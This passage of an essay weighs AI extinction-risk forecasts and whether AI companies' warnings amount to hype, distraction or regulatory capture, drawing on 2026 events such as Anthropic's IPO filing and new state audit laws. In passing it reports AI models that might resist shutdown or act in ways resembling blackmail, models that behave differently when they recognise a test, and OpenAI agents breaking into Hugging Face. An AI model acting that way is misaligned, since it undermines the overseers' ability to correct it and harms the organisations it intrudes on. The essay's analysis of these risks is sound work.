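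The essay also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable. This is a good reason to ask about catastrophes instead, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. But asking about them doesn't make the danger smaller, since a catastrophe short of extinction is more likely than extinction.

Finally, many prominent forecasters know one another. Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in 2013, and in 2017 he said that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano. If three people form their views in the same conversations, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. Their estimates still differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10% to 25% for Amodei, 46% for Christiano and more than 95% for Yudkowsky.

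Some experts decline to estimate the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors gave 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

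### Why decisions still need an estimate

AI Impacts replies that every policy is already a bet on a guess about the future. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance, p, of an accident costing $1 trillion. The rule saves p/2 × $1 trillion on average, so it pays for itself when p is above 2%. A regulator who accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if p were below 2%, even if nobody says so. Stating the estimate at least lets other people challenge it.

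It also shows which disagreements matter. People who put the risk at 10% or 25% should support that rule, while LeCun, who puts it below 0.01%, should oppose it. The exact median of a survey therefore matters less than whether the risk is plausibly high enough to justify a precaution. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey agreed more about what to do than about the odds, with 72% wanting safety research to be given higher priority.

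Low estimates also need careful interpretation. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If they do, their low estimates are not an argument against restrictions, just as a low forecast of road deaths that assumes speed limits is not an argument for abolishing those limits.

### Multiplying the premises

A common way to reach a low figure is to break the danger into steps and multiply. If each of the five premises of the argument about one company has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

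0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. But the premises are not independent. If AI turns out to be very good at research, then the company's speed-up, the feedback loop and the failure of safeguards to keep pace all become likelier together.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is like this, in which case each premise has an 80% chance, and a 50% chance that it isn't, in which case each has a 20% chance. Taken singly, every premise still has a 50% chance. The chance that all five hold is now

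0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.16

The fourth premise is that the systems could cause global harm, which could happen by three routes: loss of control, misuse or concentrated power. If each route on its own has the probability given above, the premise as a whole is more likely than that, because one route is enough.

| Assumption | One route to harm | Three routes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Premises independent | 3% | 5% |
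| Premises share a cause | 16% | 20% |

Dependence between the premises can also lower the figure. If a visible speed-up frightened governments into acting, the first two premises would make the third less likely. If the chance of the third fell to 20%, the original 3% would drop to about 1%.

When a forecaster estimates the danger by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, the result depends heavily on how the forecaster connects the steps and how many there are. Splitting one 50% premise into two 50% premises halves the result, even with no new information about AI.

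## Self-interest, hype and regulatory capture

Some people who give high estimates of the danger also stand to make a great deal of money from AI. Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the price of its November 2026 share sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Critics therefore suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them.

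Alexander distinguishes three versions of this suspicion. The first is that the warnings advertise the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third, and most popular, is that the warnings lead to rules that only a few large companies can meet, which shuts out their competitors. Each charge needs its own evidence, because advertising affects customers and investors, distraction affects the public and legislators, and regulatory capture works through the law.

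### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic's share filing does not fit well with the view that AI companies' warnings are advertising, since we would expect advertising to stress dangers that make the models sound powerful and leave out those that make them sound defective. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but also that its models might resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It admitted that it cannot fully assess a model's safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. These disclosures would not help Anthropic sell Claude to customers such as banks. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, said that such misbehaviour gives small investors reason to doubt whether AI companies can keep growing (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential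 risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)).

However, American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company that hides a known danger risks lawsuits. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks. The founders' letter in the same filing is closer to advertising, presenting Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

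The warnings did not scare investors away. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, up 17%. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company and its founders raised more than $107 billion, including private placements. It is much harder to tell whether the warnings attracted any investors. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion in November, but this followed a briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly when Amodei published his September essay, so there are no market prices from just before and just after it to compare.

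A share price would be a poor test even with better data. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, a column in The Business Times, points out that investors profit if the fears are overblown and that nothing will matter if the fears are right. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction has no reason on that account to buy shares in a supermarket chain instead, because extinction would make those worthless too. Smaller disasters are different, because an accident that led to lawsuits or a ban would hurt Anthropic far more than the supermarket.

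The founders had a financial motive to keep investors interested. They sold more than 23 million of their shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts each founder's wealth at more than $20 billion, so each would still keep about $4 billion. However, Amodei told investors that Anthropic wants to "underpromise and overdeliver", according to Kiplinger's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

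Critics of hype often bring up GPT-2. In 2019, Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought this model too dangerous to release, and it now looks harmless. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, cites it as one of several false alarms. He allows that AI leaders may be sincere and mostly blames the echo chamber they live in. That is a criticism of their judgement, and it could be right even if warnings had never helped any company commercially.

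Amodei responded to the charge of hype in a 2025 interview, saying that some of his claims "just can be verified now" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). The attack on Hugging Face the following year is a good example of verifiable evidence. OpenAI can't have invented the incident to promote a model, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

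### Distraction from present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If doomsday talk crowds out other concerns, reading about extinction should make people worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about existential risk, another five about immediate harms, a third five about benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the last experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more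 likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce.

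These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge. But five headlines may not have the same effect as three years of news coverage, and newspaper space is limited, so one story can displace another even if readers are able to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

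California's legislators still act on AI's present harms despite the warnings about extinction. On 10 September 2026, the day after signing two laws on AI audits, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three on children's online safety, one of which protects minors who use companion chatbots. On 30 September he signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In November, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres. Nobody knows how many such measures there would have been without the warnings.

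### How rules can serve the companies they govern

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation and that governments then run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 100 million customers and the money goes to ten companies. Each company gains $10 million and has good reason to lobby for the rule, while a customer who loses $1 has little reason to fight it. One of Stigler's examples was American air travel, where the regulator had not allowed any new major airline since 1938.

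Such a rule is easier to pass if somebody respectable also wants it. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons. The bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition, and they profited from it whether or not the Baptists were sincere. Politicians could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists in public. In the case of AI, researchers who fear extinction would be the Baptists and companies that want fewer competitors would be the bootleggers, although the founder of an AI company could be both.

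*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely in AI because the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals could also try to capture an AI regulator, because AI threatens their income.

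A rule could shut out AI companies in at least three ways. The simplest is a fixed cost. If an audit costs every developer $2 million a year (an invented figure), it weighs far more on small companies:

| Developer's annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $32.6 billion (twice Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026) | 0.006% |

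Licensing could also favor established companies. If developers needed permission to train a model, an established company with many lawyers would probably get it sooner than a newcomer, and the regulator might treat that company's practices as the standard.

The third way is to restrict open models. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release would effectively ban open models, since their developers cannot recall them. Anthropic's investors already worry about cheaper open competitors, so closed developers would gain from such a ban. Capture in Stigler's sense is therefore most likely in rules on open models. But the safety argument for these rules is unusually strong, so people concerned about safety and companies that would profit (Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers) would support the same rule.

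### What companies ask for

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler did, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, whether too strict or too weak. In early 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Most of these experts feared that companies would win weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those three experts doubted that this mattered. One said that AI companies had not yet sold enough to make such barriers a goal, but that is now out of date. The other said that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a good point about frontier models, but the barriers could still matter to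 smaller companies that build cheaper ones. Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (in 15 interviews), or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. One researcher described another kind of distraction, unrelated to extinction, in which companies draw attention to generated text and images while police, military and surveillance uses are ignored. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to match it.

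These interviews predate the laws of 2025 and 2026, but newer research has similar findings. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 articles about AI policy from 2023 to 2025 and identifies 249 cases that fit patterns of capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common kinds. The count doesn't measure how often these tactics worked.

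Companies are also spending more on lobbying. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog's estimate, and the companies' figures are not strictly comparable because they used different accounting methods. Such spending is ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

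The lobbying totals do not show what the companies wanted. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)). OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and for protection from competition law when it shares information with rivals. Companies might need that protection to agree to develop AI more slowly, but they could also use it to fix prices.

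Far more money went into the November elections, where two groups with AI money fought each other:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Funding | $80 million raised, half of it from Anthropic | $125 million from donors including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman |
| Spending on the elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
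| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The funding figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because many of its candidates held safe seats.

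Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong about the elections when he complained in October that "all the money" was against regulation. Anthropic's roughly $40 million for Public First, which supports regulation, was about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, but its president, Brockman, gave $25 million to the group that opposes strict ones. He withdrew a second donation of the same size after employees protested.

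Under Stigler's theory, the leading firms would all want strict rules, but the leading AI companies are divided. We would expect Anthropic's spending both from a company that sincerely fears its technology and from one that wants to burden its competitors. Looking at who pays under the laws that passed helps distinguish these motives.

### Who pays under the new laws

| Law | Who has to comply | Effect on smaller developers |
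|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | No duty to buy an audit, but those who cannot afford one may miss some legal protection |
| Illinois's audit law | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | None below the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Mainly developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Few duties or none below the threshold |
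| The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models | Mainly developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train | Depends on the size of the model, whatever the company earns |

Anthropic supported California's two bills. So did OpenAI, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create separate rules for one state (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The leading developers' support fits the charge of regulatory capture, but the contents of the laws do not. Auditors have to register, keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. Developers do not have to hire them, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the bills, said that industry should not "simply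 grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but a company can still assess itself if it does not hire an auditor.

Large developers do get one modest advantage, because an audit can help reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm, and a small developer may not be able to afford one. Established auditors may gain more than any AI company, because the law will bar unregistered auditors from this work. Newsom has since ordered officials to consider placing inspectors inside frontier companies, which would put new burdens on those companies.

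Revenue thresholds do the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts, since large companies bear the cost of compliance and their small competitors do not. But they weaken safety, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a dangerous model and escape the main duties. The version of New York's act that legislators first passed would have covered such a company, because its threshold was $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models. Later amendments based the threshold on revenue instead. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes an advertisement, paid for by Leading the Future, that accused Bores's act of crushing innovation, although even the first version did not cover small developers.

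The EU's threshold would cover the start-up, but it could become a barrier to small companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million now would cost $10 million in four years and would still count as large. A smaller company also sought weaker rules in the EU's law. Wei and colleagues recount that Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it.

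So far, these laws give little support to the claim that warnings have helped large companies shut out small ones. There is more evidence that companies seek weak rules. For example, the voluntary White House accord largely left companies to check themselves.

### Alexander's three replies

Alexander calls all three charges "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

He argues first that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. Yoshua Bengio never worked for one of them, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but Yandle's Baptists were sincere too, and a company can profit from a worry it did not create. Academics may also be less independent than they seem, since experts in ten of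 the 17 interviews named influencing academics as one of the industry's methods. However, companies are unlikely to pay academics to say that the companies' products might kill everybody.

Alexander's second reply is that the leaders of AI companies held these views before they had companies. In 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he spoke publicly about his fear of an arms race. Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired, suggested a coalition of AI developers to prevent one. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This history makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. However, money can influence how people act on a belief even if they still hold it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate nine months before its share sale. A leading company also has an interest in believing that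 a careful company must stay at the front.

His third reply is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in 2026 mostly support this. On Election Day two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and several Democrats won after campaigning against the industry (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The warnings were not the only cause, since data centres and computer attacks also turned voters against AI. A critic could answer that the backlash hurts the whole industry, while one company might gain by looking more careful than the rest. But that reputation did not protect Anthropic from protests. On the day its shares began trading, Coxon joined a demonstration outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI.

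### When only the company has the evidence

A warning can still be true when the company giving it has these motives. A company that makes smoke alarms has a reason to exaggerate the danger of fire, but fire is still dangerous. The company's motive hardly matters when outsiders can check its claim, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos Preview.

It matters more when the company alone holds the evidence. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an unreleased model has some dangerous ability. If it does, the company will announce this with a probability of 90%. If it does not, a company with nothing to gain would wrongly announce it 10% of the time, and a company that profits from the announcement would do so 60% of the time. After an announcement by the disinterested company, the chance that the model has the ability is

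0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

After the same announcement by the company that profits, it is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The motive makes the announcement much weaker evidence, but it does not turn it into evidence of the opposite.

We should also consider whether a claim serves the company's interests. An admission that its models broke into other organisations deserves more trust than a promise that its safeguards work, because the admission exposes the company to lawsuits. Other claims are harder to judge. Anthropic said in September that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. That is probably lower than the figure a company trying to impress people would have produced, but it covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, and METR never carried out its planned check.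 The same caution applies to the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argues that governments need AI developers' help to regulate AI sensibly, because developers understand it best. That is true, but regulators then depend on companies that choose what to reveal. OpenAI, for instance, published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for AI research, which would let officials question a company's evidence without relying on the company to explain it.
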